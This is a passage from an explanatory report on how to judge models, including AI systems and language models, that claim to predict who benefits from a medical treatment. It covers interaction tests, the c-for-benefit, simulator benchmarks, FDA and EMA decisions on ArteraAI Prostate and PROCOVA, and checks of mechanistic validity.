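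Randomisation also let the researchers test each model's advice. By chance, some patients had received the treatment that the model would have recommended and others had received the opposite, so comparing their outcomes gives an estimate of the benefit of following the advice. For the model with the higher AUC, remission was 2.1 percentage points more common among patients whose treatment matched the advice. Recommending the combination to everybody would have produced a difference of 4.7 points. The other model's advice was better than giving everybody the combination by an estimated half a point only, and the confidence interval included a loss of 3 points.

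### Interaction tests

A maker may claim only that its software separates patients who benefit more from those who benefit less. The usual test of such a claim is for an *interaction*, which means that the treatment's effect differs between groups. With two groups, the interaction is the effect in one minus the effect in the other. With a continuous score, statisticians fit an equation such as

outcome = a + b × treatment + c × score + d × (treatment × score)

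and test whether d differs from zero. If c is large and d is zero, the score forecasts the outcome well and carries no information about who gains more from the treatment on that scale. An AUC depends heavily on c and can be high in either case. (An interaction result from trial data is part of the case for ArteraAI Prostate.)

Which patients benefit more can depend on the scale used. At the invented hospital, the drug cuts the risk for severe patients by 20 percentage points and for mild patients by 5. In relative terms, mild patients benefit slightly more, because the drug halves their risk but cuts that of severe patients by 40%. A maker should say in advance which scale its claim uses. Doctors and patients mostly need the figure in percentage points, since it shows how many people the drug would save.

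A score that predicts only risk can help to predict absolute benefit, provided that a trial has already shown that the treatment works. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *External validation and application of a machine learning–based model for diabetes progression*, tested such a score on 3,081 people with raised blood sugar in a US trial. The score uses five blood measurements and was developed with data from Chinese patients. Among participants on placebo, it predicted who would develop diabetes within three years with an AUC of 0.74. Other participants had been assigned to the drug metformin or an intensive lifestyle programme, and the benefit differed between high-risk and low-risk participants (P = 0.03 for the interaction). Doctors would have to give metformin to about 6 high-risk people or about 67 low-risk people to prevent one case of diabetes, which means it reduces absolute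 risk by roughly 17 percentage points in the high-risk group and 1.5 in the low-risk group. The team planned the analysis long after the trial had ended, but they could not have chosen the cutoff between the groups to fit the American results, because it came from the earlier Chinese study.

Models that predict the treatment effect directly have a weaker record than those that group patients by predicted risk. *Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 reports that together analysed 162 trials, and found credible, clinically important differences in effect in 24 of the reports. The reviewers judged 87% of claimed differences credible when researchers had grouped patients by predicted risk, but only 32% when a model had estimated the effect itself. The 41 analyses that used effect models typically tried 17 characteristics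 that might change the effect, and only 10 included a test on external data. Twelve of the 41 used trials in which the treatment had no overall effect. In eleven of those twelve, researchers claimed to have found patients who responded differently, and the reviewers judged three of those claims credible.

The gap between 87% and 32% is partly due to the scoring, because the reviewers' criteria favour a single factor with strong prior support, and a risk score is designed to be one. The review also covered only reports that cited a particular set of recommendations on such modelling, so practice elsewhere may be worse. Even so, a regulator has good reason to ask for external data when a maker built its model by searching through many characteristics to find those that matter.

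### How many patients an interaction test needs

Most trials enrol enough patients to detect a treatment's average effect, but usually too few to show that the effect varies. Gelman (2023) explains the arithmetic in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*. Suppose half of the N patients in a trial get the treatment, and the patients fall into two equal groups, such as men and women. Let σ be the standard deviation of the outcome within each group and arm.

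- The average effect is the difference between two means, each from N/2 patients. Its standard error is √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N.
- The interaction is a difference between two differences, and so involves four means, each from N/4 patients. Its standard error is √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N.

The standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effect, so a trial needs four times as many patients to estimate the interaction as precisely. If the interaction is also only half as large as the average effect, detecting it with the same power takes sixteen times as many patients.

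| Effect in one group | Effect in the other | Average effect | Interaction | Patients needed, compared with the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 20 | 40 | The same |
| 30 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 4 times |
| 25 | 15 | 20 | 10 | 16 times |

If 1,000 patients are enough to detect the average effect, a maker who claims the pattern in the bottom row would need 16,000. The number rises further if the software divides patients into groups of unequal size. The formula in *Impact of misspecifying the distribution of a prognostic factor on power* (Reichmann, LaValley and colleagues, 2013) implies that the test needs about 2.8 times as many patients when the software singles out only 10% of them as when it splits them equally.

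A trial with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect has only a 10% chance of detecting an interaction half that size. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that the software doesn't work. A positive result is also hard to trust, because only an overestimate can reach statistical significance in a trial this small. Gelman calculates that the significant estimates would average more than three times the true size. A reviewer should expect the benefit in the group the maker highlights to be smaller in the next trial.

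Sixteen is a rule of thumb because it depends on a guess about the size of the interaction. If a drug acts on one mutation and does nothing for patients without it, as in the top row, an ordinary trial might be large enough. For subtler differences, makers can pool trials of the same treatment. Selby and colleagues examined 72 analyses, 28 of which did this.

### The c-for-benefit

Researchers often summarise discrimination for benefit with the *c-for-benefit*, an adaptation of the AUC. The method uses a similar patient from the other arm as a stand-in for the outcome that nobody observed. Maas, Kent and colleagues (2023), in *Performance metrics for models designed to predict treatment effect*, calculate it as follows:

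1. Match each untreated patient with the most similar treated patient.
2. Score each pair 1 if only the treated patient survived, −1 if only the untreated patient did, and 0 if their outcomes were the same. This is the pair's observed benefit.
3. Subtract the treated patient's predicted risk with treatment from the untreated patient's predicted risk without it. This is the pair's predicted benefit.
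4. Compare every two pairs whose observed benefits differ. The c-for-benefit is the share of comparisons in which the pair with the larger observed benefit also has the larger predicted benefit.

The scale is the same as the AUC's, but in practice even a perfect model scores well below 1. When Maas and colleagues simulated outcomes for participants in the diabetes trial described above, the model that generated the outcomes scored only 0.639.

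An altered version of the model predicted an average benefit of 20.9 percentage points when the true figure was 13.0, yet its c-for-benefit fell only slightly, to 0.633. A maker could therefore greatly overstate how well a drug works with almost no drop in this score, but a check of calibration for benefit would expose the error.

The score can also be lower for a perfect predictor than for random guessing. *Methodological concerns about “concordance-statistic for benefit” as a measure of discrimination* (Xia, Gustafson and Sadatsafavi, 2023) gives an imaginary example about breast cancer surgery, in which half the patients have low-grade tumours and half have high-grade ones.

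| Tumour | Surgery helps | Makes no difference | Surgery harms | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-grade | 74% | 1% | 25% | 49 points |
| High-grade | 68% | 18% | 14% | 54 points |

The best possible predictor gives high-grade patients the higher figure because their net benefit is larger. But if we pick one patient of each kind at random, the low-grade patient benefits more from surgery 24% of the time and the high-grade patient 22% of the time, and surgery affects them equally in the remaining cases. The c-for-benefit counts which patient benefits more but not by how much, so the best predictor scores 0.491. Such failures are usually small. Xia and colleagues searched many combinations for them, and in the cases they found, the median score was 0.492 and the lowest was 0.419. These failures matter most when two models have similar scores and a maker wants to present one as superior.

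Another weakness is that the score depends on how the analyst pairs patients. Analysts can match patients on their characteristics or on their predicted benefit. In the populations that Xia and colleagues simulated, this choice usually changed the score by less than 0.05 but sometimes by as much as 0.25. A regulator who accepts the c-for-benefit should at least require the maker to specify the matching method in advance.

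Xia and colleagues suggest measuring how widely the predicted benefits vary. This avoids the problems with matching, but predictions can vary widely and still be wrong, so the measure is useful only once the maker has shown that the model is well calibrated for benefit. *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy*, a study of a kidney disease, uses another method alongside the c-for-benefit. It ranks patients by predicted benefit and estimates the treatment's average effect in successively larger fractions of the ranking, starting from the top. If the ranking is informative, the effect should be largest at the top and decline towards the overall average. This is easier for a reviewer to interpret because each estimate is an ordinary comparison between treated and untreated patients.

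### Simulated patients and trials

Some newer systems simulate a patient's whole course under different treatments. Developers call them *world models*, a term from robotics and reinforcement learning for a system that learns how a situation changes from one moment to the next and how actions affect it. Qazi, Nadeem and Yaqub (2025), in *Beyond Generative AI*, survey the medical versions, which include a system that generates images of a tumour after treatment and one that continues patients' medical histories after training on billions of recorded events. They sort these systems into four levels:

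- L1: predicting what happens next;
- L2: predicting what happens next given an action, such as a treatment;
- L3: simulating alternative courses to support a decision;
- L4: planning or controlling the actions.

Most of the systems are at L1 or L2. Developers outside robotics rarely specify the treatment's dose and timing or check whether the simulated effects are right. Qazi and colleagues warn that simulated futures "may be realistic, but incorrect about treatment effects". A world model learns how likely each next state is, given the patient's current state and the treatment doctors chose. This equals the probability if the treatment were imposed only if the recorded state captures everything that influenced the doctors' choice. *Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) also distinguishes simulating an intervention from inferring its causal effect, and describes the evidence for these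 systems as largely retrospective or simulated.

Qazi and colleagues assign a level according to what a system is built to do, so a system could reach L3 and still be wrong about every drug. To check L3 systems, they recommend data from other sites, matched groups of patients, natural experiments and clinicians' judgement. But data from other sites and clinicians' judgement can reflect the same confounding as the original data.

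*Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (Koyun, November 2026) proposed a test based on randomised trials instead. Koyun started with 30,119 completed phase 2 and 3 trials with results posted on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US trial registry, and extracted 9,996 comparisons between a treatment arm and a control arm from 7,207 of them. Nearly all of these trials were randomised. The simulator must predict the difference between the arms. The main results concern outcomes that each patient either has or does not have, such as remission. For these, Koyun trained a model on 3,136 comparisons posted before 2023 and tested it on 878 later ones, from 655 trials.

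#### The intervention-blind copy

A simulator can predict such differences fairly well without knowing anything about the drug. The disease, the outcome and the type of control arm already narrow down the likely result. To measure what knowledge of the treatment adds, Koyun trained a second copy of the model on the same trials with every field that identified the treatment removed. *Interventional skill* compares the two copies' mean squared errors:

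interventional skill = 1 − (error with the treatment shown ÷ error with the treatment hidden)

A score of 0 means naming the treatment did not help, and a negative score means it made the predictions worse. Koyun also tested three language models, which read each trial's registered plan with the treatment either shown or hidden. In the table, "error removed" is measured against a baseline that always predicts the average difference from the training trials.

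| System | Error removed, treatment hidden | Error removed, treatment shown | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the registry | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

Sonnet 5, the strongest of the three language models, had 43% of the baseline error when shown the treatment and 54% when the treatment was hidden. Showing it the treatment therefore reduced its error by a fraction of 0.20 (1 − 43/54). Even a perfect simulator could score at most about 0.82 on this measure, because trial results vary by chance.

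The registry-trained model did better when it was not given the treatment, although the third column alone would suggest that all four systems predict treatment effects. Its negative score mostly reflects how it combined the text about the drug with the other text, and alternative designs scored between −0.05 and 0.00. Koyun therefore interprets the result as no detectable skill. Using earlier trials of the same drug to correct the blind predictions did not help either, with a score of −0.04 (−0.17 to 0.05).

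#### Does the language model use the treatment?

Koyun ran two further checks on Sonnet 5. The first swapped the descriptions of the treatment and control arms. A simulator that uses the treatment properly should then predict the opposite difference. Sonnet 5 reversed the sign of its prediction in 86% of 742 comparisons, while the registry-trained model did so in 7%. The second check replaced the drug with an unrelated one, such as an allergy drug in a trial for heart disease. The predicted effects shrank, and the error was 87% larger than when the drug was hidden. Both checks used a fuller prompt that included the arm descriptions posted with the results, which can contain hints about the outcome. Sonnet 5's interventional skill was 0.27 with that prompt, so the checks do not apply exactly to the version that scored 0.20.

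Sonnet 5 may also have seen some of the results during training. Koyun could not test this directly because none of the 878 comparisons came from a trial that was completed and reported after the model's training data ended. Llama 3.1 has an earlier cutoff, December 2023, and 217 comparisons came from trials with no results published before then. Llama 3.1's interventional skill was 0.01 (−0.10 to 0.12) on these comparisons and 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) on the rest. This is consistent with the model having memorised published results, but chance could also explain the difference (−0.24 to 0.06).

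Interventional skill can also understate what the treatment information contributes, because hiding the treatment's name does not hide every clue to it. A trial's eligibility rules and outcome often suggest the type of drug. Haiku 4.5 guessed the drug class correctly 45% of the time from the blind prompt alone, compared with 2% by chance. Koyun therefore calls interventional skill a conservative lower bound on the treatment information's contribution. That is reasonable for the contribution to accuracy, but some of it could still come from memorised old results, which would not help predict the effects of a new drug.

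Koyun lists other limits. Many trials never post their results, so the benchmark covers a selected sample. The benchmark pairs arms using rules, and an audit found 96 of 100 pairs valid. Only 76 were valid in an earlier version, and correcting the errors lowered Sonnet 5's score with the fuller prompt from 0.39 to 0.27. Sonnet 5 was also overconfident, since its 90% intervals contained the actual result only 70% of the time. Koyun considers interventional skill necessary for a valid simulator but not sufficient, because a model could exploit something that merely accompanies the treatment. The benchmark also uses average differences between arms, so even a high score would not show that a simulator can tell which patients benefit.

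Regulators could still use the method, since a maker can usually produce a blind copy with one more training run or a second set of prompts. But the comparison has to use randomised results as the right answers. If it used the invented hospital's records instead, the misleading model whose only input was the drug would beat its blind copy and get a positive score.

### What no trial can show

Suppose a very large trial finds that 60% of patients survive with a treatment and 40% survive without it. This shows only that, for every 100 patients, the treatment saves 20 more than it kills. The share of patients who would survive with the treatment and die without it could be anything from 20% to 60%.

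| Of every 100 patients | Fewest saved | If the two outcomes are unrelated | Most saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive only with treatment (saved) | 20 | 36 | 60 |
| Survive only without it (killed by it) | 0 | 16 | 40 |
| Survive either way | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| Die either way | 40 | 24 | 0 |
| **Survivors if all are treated** | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| **Survivors if none are treated** | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The treatment saves at least 20% of patients, because survival rises by 20 points and only patients whom the treatment saves can raise it. It saves at most 60%, because only 60% survive with it. The trial records only one of the two outcomes for each patient, so all three columns would produce the same data. Enrolling more patients would make the 60% and 40% survival estimates more precise, but it would not narrow the range for the share saved.

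The same uncertainty applies to a single patient who took the treatment and survived. If that is all we know about her, the probability that she would have died without the treatment is between 33% (20 out of 60) and 100%.

Matching similar patients, as in the c-for-benefit, does not solve this problem. If we pair treated and untreated patients at random in this trial, only the treated patient will survive in 36% of pairs, whichever column is true. Because each pair contains two different people, this figure need not equal the share of patients whom the treatment saves. Xia and colleagues show that the c-for-benefit, when defined by patients' own benefits, depends on how each patient's outcomes with and without treatment are related, which nobody can estimate from a trial in which each patient gets only one treatment.

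Some assumptions narrow the range. If the treatment never kills anyone who would have survived without it, the share saved is exactly 20%. That assumption may be plausible for a harmless vitamin, but hardly for major surgery. If a patient's outcome with treatment is unrelated to their outcome without it, the share is 36%. There is seldom a reason to believe this, because a strong patient is more likely than a weak one to survive either way.

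Better information about patients can narrow the range without either assumption. Suppose that half of the patients are young, with survival of 90% if treated and 70% if not, and half are old, with survival of 30% and 10%. The overall figures are still 60% and 40%. But treatment can save at most 30% of the young, because only 30% would die without it, and at most 30% of the old, because only 30% survive with it. The share saved therefore lies between 20% and 30% in each group and overall. A model that predicts both risks accurately can narrow the range like this, but it will reach a single figure only if at least one of a patient's outcomes is certain or the treatment cannot help some patients and harm others.

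For a stable condition such as chronic pain, researchers can compare the two treatments by giving the same patient both in turn, if they assume that the condition has not changed in the meantime and that the first treatment has worn off.

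## How have regulators treated products said to predict benefit from treatment?

Artera sells AI that analyses images of prostate biopsies. It has evidence from a randomised trial that its AI can identify men who benefit from adding hormone therapy to radiotherapy. The FDA authorised the company's software, ArteraAI Prostate, in July 2025, but the authorisation does not include the claim that it can predict this benefit. Artera makes that claim for a separate laboratory test, which the FDA has neither cleared nor approved.

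Cancer specialists call a test *prognostic* if it forecasts the course of the disease and *predictive* if it identifies who benefits from a given treatment. A prognostic result is usually a risk under current care, while a predictive result is a treatment-effect claim.

### What the FDA authorised

ArteraAI Prostate analyses scanned biopsy slides from men diagnosed with prostate cancer. In its classification order, the FDA (2025) states that the software provides 10-year risks of distant metastasis (spread to other parts of the body) and of death from prostate cancer, to help doctors with "prognostic risk-based decisions". It is for men aged 55 or over whose cancer has not spread and who are candidates for surgery, radiotherapy or active surveillance (regular monitoring instead of immediate treatment).

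Artera trained the software on data from 10,009 men, most of them from nine randomised trials. The data showed whether each man's cancer had spread or killed him. The software gives each man one estimate per outcome, not one for each treatment he might have, so its output is not a treatment-effect claim, even though most of the men came from randomised trials.

The main clinical study was retrospective and covered 886 men at three US sites, according to Innolitics' *ArteraAI Prostate*, which reproduces the FDA's review, including its tables.

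| Software's category | Men | 10-year risk of metastasis (95% interval) | 10-year risk of death from prostate cancer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 144 | 28.1% (19.4–37.5) | 10.2% (4.7–18.2) |
| Intermediate | 214 | 6.6% (3.6–10.8) | 1.1% (0.2–3.7) |
| Low | 528 | 3.3% (1.8–5.6) | 0.6% (0.1–2.0) |
| All | 886 | 8.1% (6.1–10.4) | 2.3% (1.2–3.8) |

The FDA concluded that the risks in the high and low categories differed from the overall risk by a clinically significant amount. Only 13 men died of prostate cancer, so the figures for death are rough, and they differ little between the intermediate and low categories.

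Artera also had to show that the software gives consistent results. Three laboratories together scanned each of 52 biopsies 15 times. Of the 46 biopsies that were not close to a cutoff, 45 stayed in the same category every time. All six borderline biopsies changed category in some scans.

The FDA then checked the categories within each treatment group. Among men in the high category, the 10-year risk of metastasis was 23.1% under active surveillance, 33.4% after radiotherapy and 22.6% after surgery. The higher figure after radiotherapy may reflect confounding, if doctors chose radiotherapy for men with more dangerous cancers. Only 24 men in the high category were under surveillance, so their true risk could be anywhere from 8% to 43%. The analysis supports the FDA's narrower conclusion that the software identifies men at high risk whichever treatment they have. It cannot show the effect of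 hormone therapy, because the radiotherapy group included both men who had it and men who did not.

The FDA placed the software in Class II and set *special controls*, requirements that also apply to later devices of the same type:

- The labelling must describe the inputs, outputs and intended users, and the situations in which the device may fail.
- The labelling must tell users to combine the result with a complete standard evaluation of the patient.
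- The maker must describe its training and test data and show that results are reproducible.
- The maker must test the device on independent clinical data that represent the intended patients, and analyse relevant subgroups.

None of these controls requires a comparison of treated and untreated patients. That fits the FDA's definition of the device type as software that provides "prognostic risk estimates" for people with diagnosed cancer. The authorisation's predetermined change control plan only lets Artera add compatible slide scanners. In its review, the FDA does not explain why the indications are limited to prognosis or say whether Artera asked for broader ones.

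When the FDA weighed benefits against risks, it wrote that the device may help to reduce "under or over treatment". That claim is plausible for men in the low category, who have little to gain from extra treatment, but the high category's 28% risk does not show how much hormone therapy would help.

Artera has since used ArteraAI Prostate as the predicate for a second product, ArteraAI Breast. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a retrospective study of 1,271 breast cancer patients, and the product is again indicated only for prognosis. The FDA does allow some software to predict a treatment's result. For example, HeartFlow's Planner simulates how blood would flow if a doctor opened a narrowed heart artery.

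### The laboratory test and its claim

Short-term hormone therapy suppresses testosterone, which prostate cancers need to grow. Adding it to radiotherapy reduces metastasis on average, but it can cause hot flushes, sexual problems and bone loss. Most men with localised cancer never develop metastases after radiotherapy alone, so a test that showed who could safely skip the drugs would be valuable.

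In a May 2025 brochure, Artera says that its ArteraAI Prostate Test "predicts benefit from the addition of" short-term hormone therapy to radiotherapy for men with intermediate-risk cancer. The test also reports the same two 10-year risks as the FDA-authorised software, but it uses clinical information as well as biopsy images, whereas the software uses images alone. According to the brochure, a leading set of US cancer guidelines recommends the test, but the FDA has not cleared or approved it.

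Spratt, Tang and colleagues (2023) provide the evidence for the claim in *Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model for Hormone Therapy Use in Prostate Cancer*. They first trained a neural network to recognise features in 2.5 million patches of biopsy images from four trials. They then used data from 2,024 men in two of those trials to build a score for how much a man would benefit from hormone therapy. All the men in one trial had radiotherapy alone, and all those in the other also had hormone therapy. The comparison behind the score was therefore not randomised, and other differences between the trials could have distorted it.

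Spratt and colleagues fixed the model and its cutoff, then tested it on RTOG 9408, a trial they had not used in development. The trial had randomly assigned men to radiotherapy with or without four months of hormone therapy. Biopsy images were available for 1,594 of its 1,974 patients, with a median follow-up of 14.9 years. The model classed 34% of these 1,594 patients as positive, meaning likely to benefit most.

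| Group | Men | Metastasis within 15 years, radiotherapy alone | With hormone therapy | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,594 | 9.8% | 5.9% | 0.64 (0.45–0.90) |
| Model-positive | 543 | 14.4% | 4.0% | 0.34 (0.19–0.63) |
| Model-negative | 1,051 | 7.4% | 6.9% | 0.92 (0.59–1.43) |

Hormone therapy reduced the risk of metastasis by 10.5 percentage points in model-positive men and by 0.5 in model-negative men. The interaction test gave P = 0.01, so chance alone would seldom produce a difference in effect this large between the groups.

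Model-positive men also had a higher risk without hormone therapy, which could by itself give them a larger absolute benefit even if the score were purely prognostic. But if hormone therapy had reduced the rate of metastasis by the same proportion in everyone, model-positive men would have gained about 5 points and model-negative men nearly 3, a much smaller gap than the one observed. Comparing the two groups within each trial arm also suggests that the score does more than predict risk. On radiotherapy alone, model-positive men developed metastases at 1.93 times the rate of model-negative men. With hormone therapy the ratio was 0.72, although its interval (0.39 to 1.34) includes 1, which would mean no difference.

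This is much better evidence for a treatment-effect claim than an AUC would be, but it has limits:

- It does not show that model-negative men gain nothing. The published abstract of Spratt and colleagues concludes that hormone therapy "did not provide benefit" in this group, but the interval for the absolute effect runs from 2.8 points of harm to 3.7 points of benefit.
- The model did not identify men who would live longer because of hormone therapy. For overall survival, the interaction test gave P = 0.23. Spratt and colleagues note that 78% of deaths in the trial had causes other than prostate cancer, which makes a difference hard to detect. The results for death from prostate cancer itself did resemble those for metastasis.
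- There was only one validation trial, so the true difference between the groups is probably smaller than the estimate.
- Artera helped to fund the study. The paper describes the two biostatisticians who validated the model as independent, but lists Artera as their affiliation.
- The trial had too few African American men to test the model in them separately, and it predates modern imaging.

*Artificial Intelligence impact on decision-making regarding short-term ADT with prostate radiotherapy* (Wegener, Ng and colleagues, 2026) reports interim results from a trial on a separate question, how the test affects doctors' decisions about hormone therapy.

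### Why one company can make different claims for two products

The laboratory test, which Artera runs at a single laboratory in Florida, is a *laboratory-developed test*, meaning one that a laboratory designs and runs itself instead of selling to others. For decades the FDA maintained that such tests were medical devices but mostly did not enforce its device rules against them. Papagiannopoulos reports in *American Clinical Laboratory Association v. U.S. Food and Drug Administration* that the agency issued a final rule on 6 May 2024 to regulate them as devices.

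A federal court in Texas struck down the whole rule on 31 March 2025. It held that the FDA has no authority to regulate laboratory-developed tests as devices, according to Ropes & Gray's *District Court Embraces Loper Bright and Overturns FDA Laboratory Developed Test Rule* (2025). The judge relied on *Loper Bright*, a Supreme Court decision that stopped courts from deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Levenson (2025) reports that the government chose not to appeal, so the decision stands.

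Manatt's *Court Strikes Down FDA’s Final Rule on Laboratory-Developed Tests* reports the court's finding that only the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services has authority over these tests. That agency enforces a law on laboratory quality, including staff qualifications and the accuracy of measurements. The law does not require a laboratory to prove that a result helps doctors choose a treatment.

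ArteraAI Prostate is different because other pathology laboratories can install and use it. It is therefore a device, and Artera may market it only for the uses that the FDA authorised. Adding the hormone-therapy claim would require a new submission. Artera distinguishes the two products in its announcement of the FDA's decision, but says that both use the same AI platform. Doctors who hear that the FDA has authorised "ArteraAI Prostate" could easily assume that the authorisation covers the prediction about hormone therapy.

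Only the product with the weaker claim therefore needs FDA review. A randomised trial supports the other product's stronger claim, but under the court's reasoning the FDA could not stop another laboratory from offering a similar prediction based only on hospital records.

Bodies that decide what to pay for can still ask for evidence. Artera has applied for public funding in Australia, where the Medical Services Advisory Committee (MSAC) advises the government. MSAC's *ArteraAI Prostate Biopsy Assay for patients with localised prostate cancer* (2025) sets out a plan for assessing the test's two claims separately.

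| | Prognostic claim | Predictive claim |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the test with | Existing risk groups | Doctors' current way of deciding on hormone therapy |
| Reference standard | Rates of metastasis or death from prostate cancer at 10 years | Whether test-positive and test-negative men respond differently to added hormone therapy |
| Example of a suitable measure | AUC | Effect of treatment in each group |

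Under this plan, Artera could not use a high AUC to support the predictive claim. MSAC also intends to assess whether using the test changes treatment and improves health. MSAC lists the application's outcome as pending.

### Companion diagnostics

The FDA's closest precedent for regulating treatment-effect claims is the *companion diagnostic*, a test that doctors need in order to use a particular drug safely and effectively. The classic example is testing breast tumours for the protein HER2 before giving trastuzumab, a drug that targets it. The FDA generally aims to authorise the drug and the test together, and the instructions for each refer to the other. Most companion diagnostics have gone through PMA, the most demanding route for devices.

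The evidence comes from the drug's trials. Typically the drug company uses the test to decide who may enrol, then randomly assigns those patients to the drug or a comparison treatment. If the test sold differs from the one used in the trial, its maker usually retests stored samples to check that the drug also works in the patients the new test selects.

Even this does not always establish a difference in benefit. If a company enrols only patients with a positive result, the trial can show that the drug works for them, but not that it fails in everyone else. If RTOG 9408 had enrolled only the 543 model-positive men, it would have produced the same hazard ratio of 0.34 and no information about the other 1,051. To show that a test separates those who benefit from those who do not, researchers have to randomise treatment among patients with negative results as well as those with positive results.

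Artera's test does not fit the usual pattern, because hormone therapy was in use long before the test existed and no drug company needs the test to win approval. But regulators have sometimes accepted evidence from completed trials. In 2009 the FDA changed the labels of two bowel cancer drugs, cetuximab and panitumumab, to advise against using them for tumours with certain mutations in the KRAS gene. Researchers had reanalysed earlier trials by mutation status and found no benefit in patients with those mutations. Spratt and colleagues used the same general approach for a score from a neural network. The evidence for KRAS was stronger in that several trials agreed and biologists could explain why the mutations would make the drugs ineffective.

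The FDA also recognises *complementary diagnostics*, which inform a decision about a drug without being essential to its use. A test like Artera's would be closer to this category, because doctors already prescribe hormone therapy without it.

### AI forecasts inside a drug trial

Regulators have been more willing to accept AI predictions of how a patient would fare without treatment when a randomised trial is used to estimate the treatment's effect. The EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) accepts one such method for phase 2 and 3 trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score on a memory test.

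The method has three steps:

1. Train a model on patients from earlier trials or studies to forecast how a patient would do on the control treatment, often a placebo.
2. Use the expected accuracy of the forecasts to calculate how many patients the new trial needs.
3. Run the trial with a real control group, and include each patient's forecast in the statistical analysis as a *covariate*, a characteristic from before treatment for which the analysis adjusts.

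The company behind the method, Unlearn, calls the simulated patients "digital twins" in Unlearn's *Summary of the EMA September 2022 Qualification Opinion for PROCOVA™* (2022). The name suggests that a computer model stands in for a person, but the forecast has a much smaller role in the analysis. The estimated effect is

(average outcome on the drug − average outcome on placebo) − c × (average forecast on the drug − average forecast on placebo),

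where c measures how closely outcomes follow forecasts within the trial.

Suppose that patients on a dementia drug lose 6 points on a memory test and patients on placebo lose 8, a raw difference of 2 points. By chance, the drug group was slightly healthier at the start, and its average forecast loss was 0.5 points smaller. If c is 0.8, the analysis subtracts 0.4 points (0.8 × 0.5) for this imbalance and puts the drug's estimated benefit at 1.6 points.

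If the model overestimates everybody's decline by 3 points, the error is the same in both groups and cancels out. If the forecasts are unrelated to what happens, c will be close to zero and the adjustment will do almost nothing. More generally, randomisation makes any forecast based on information from before randomisation the same on average in both groups. The EMA therefore concludes that the estimate is unbiased even if the model performs poorly, provided that the trial is large enough.

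Adjusting for a good forecast makes the estimate of the treatment effect more precise. If r is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, a trial needs roughly 1 − r² times as many patients as it would without adjustment. With a correlation of 0.5, a company could enrol 750 patients instead of 1,000. If the correlation turned out to be 0.3, it would have needed 910, and a trial with 750 would be more likely to miss a real effect. The EMA therefore wants companies to measure the correlation on data they did not use for training, and to allow for uncertainty when they reduce a trial's size.

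Using forecasts to replace the placebo group would be different, because errors in the forecasts would distort the drug's estimated effect. In the dementia example, a model that overestimated decline by 3 points would forecast a loss of 11 points without the drug. Since patients on the drug lost 6, the drug would appear to prevent 5 points of decline instead of 2. The trial data would not reveal the error, because every patient received the drug.

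The EMA's opinion does not endorse any particular forecasting model or a general procedure for building one. It also excludes analyses in which the treatment's effect varies with patients' characteristics, so a company cannot cite it as support for software that claims to predict who will benefit. EFSPI, a European federation of pharmaceutical statisticians, lists the opinion alongside the FDA's May 2023 guidance on covariate adjustment in drug trials. Like the opinion, that guidance concerns randomised trials. It allows companies to adjust for characteristics measured before treatment, but not to replace a control group with forecasts.

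## What would show that a model has the mechanism right?

Software that tells a doctor what a treatment will do has no control group to correct it, so a poor forecast can do more harm than it would in a trial with a real control group. The software's prediction is easier to believe if the model has *mechanistic validity*, meaning that it represents the process by which the treatment acts and not only patterns that accompany it. As evidence, a maker may offer equations taken from physiology, a causal diagram drawn from medical knowledge, or an inspection of what a trained network computes, each of which supports a different conclusion.

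### Equations from physiology

Some relationships in the body hold whichever treatment a doctor chooses. Suppose the kidneys remove 80% of a drug and the liver removes the rest. If a patient's kidneys work half as well as normal, her body clears the drug at 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6 times the normal rate. The usual dose would give her an average concentration about 1.7 times as high (1 ÷ 0.6), so she needs 60% of it. If a trial enrolled only people with healthy kidneys, a model that had only learned patterns from that trial would have no data on patients like her.

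Doctors can check the predicted concentration with blood tests. But the equation predicts only that, and predicting whether the patient will survive requires a further assumption, such as that a given concentration helps people with kidney disease as much as it helps others.

Assumptions like this have been badly wrong before. After a heart attack, people with extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors used to prescribe encainide and flecainide, which suppress extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial randomised only patients whose extra beats these drugs had already suppressed. In results published in 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. Doctors had been wrong to assume that suppressing extra beats this way would protect patients.

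### Causal diagrams

A causal diagram shows what affects what, with an arrow from each cause to its effect. For the invented hospital, it would have arrows from severity to the drug, from severity to death, and from the drug to death. The diagram contains no numbers, but an analyst can see from it the need to adjust for severity. If a nurse says that doctors also hold the drug back from frail patients, the analyst adds frailty to the diagram and learns that the analysis needs data on frailty, which the records lack.

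Data can show that a causal diagram is wrong. Suppose a maker says that the drug works only by killing bacteria, and that nothing missing from the diagram affects both the bacterial count and death. Then, among equally ill patients with the same count after treatment, those on the drug should die as often as those not on it. If they die less often, the diagram is wrong. Matching death rates don't prove it right, because different diagrams can imply the same pattern. The arrows have to come from experiments or from knowledge of how the hospital works, so a reviewer should ask where each arrow came from and why other possible arrows were left out.

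### Saliency maps and other explanations

Many medical AI systems contain neither physiological equations nor a causal diagram. Their makers may instead offer an explanation of the network's output, such as a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of an image that most affected the output. The map is often made by calculating how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly.

The map may not even describe the network correctly. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced networks' learned values with random numbers. Some popular methods produced almost the same maps as before, so those maps could reveal little about what the networks had learned. Other methods passed the test.

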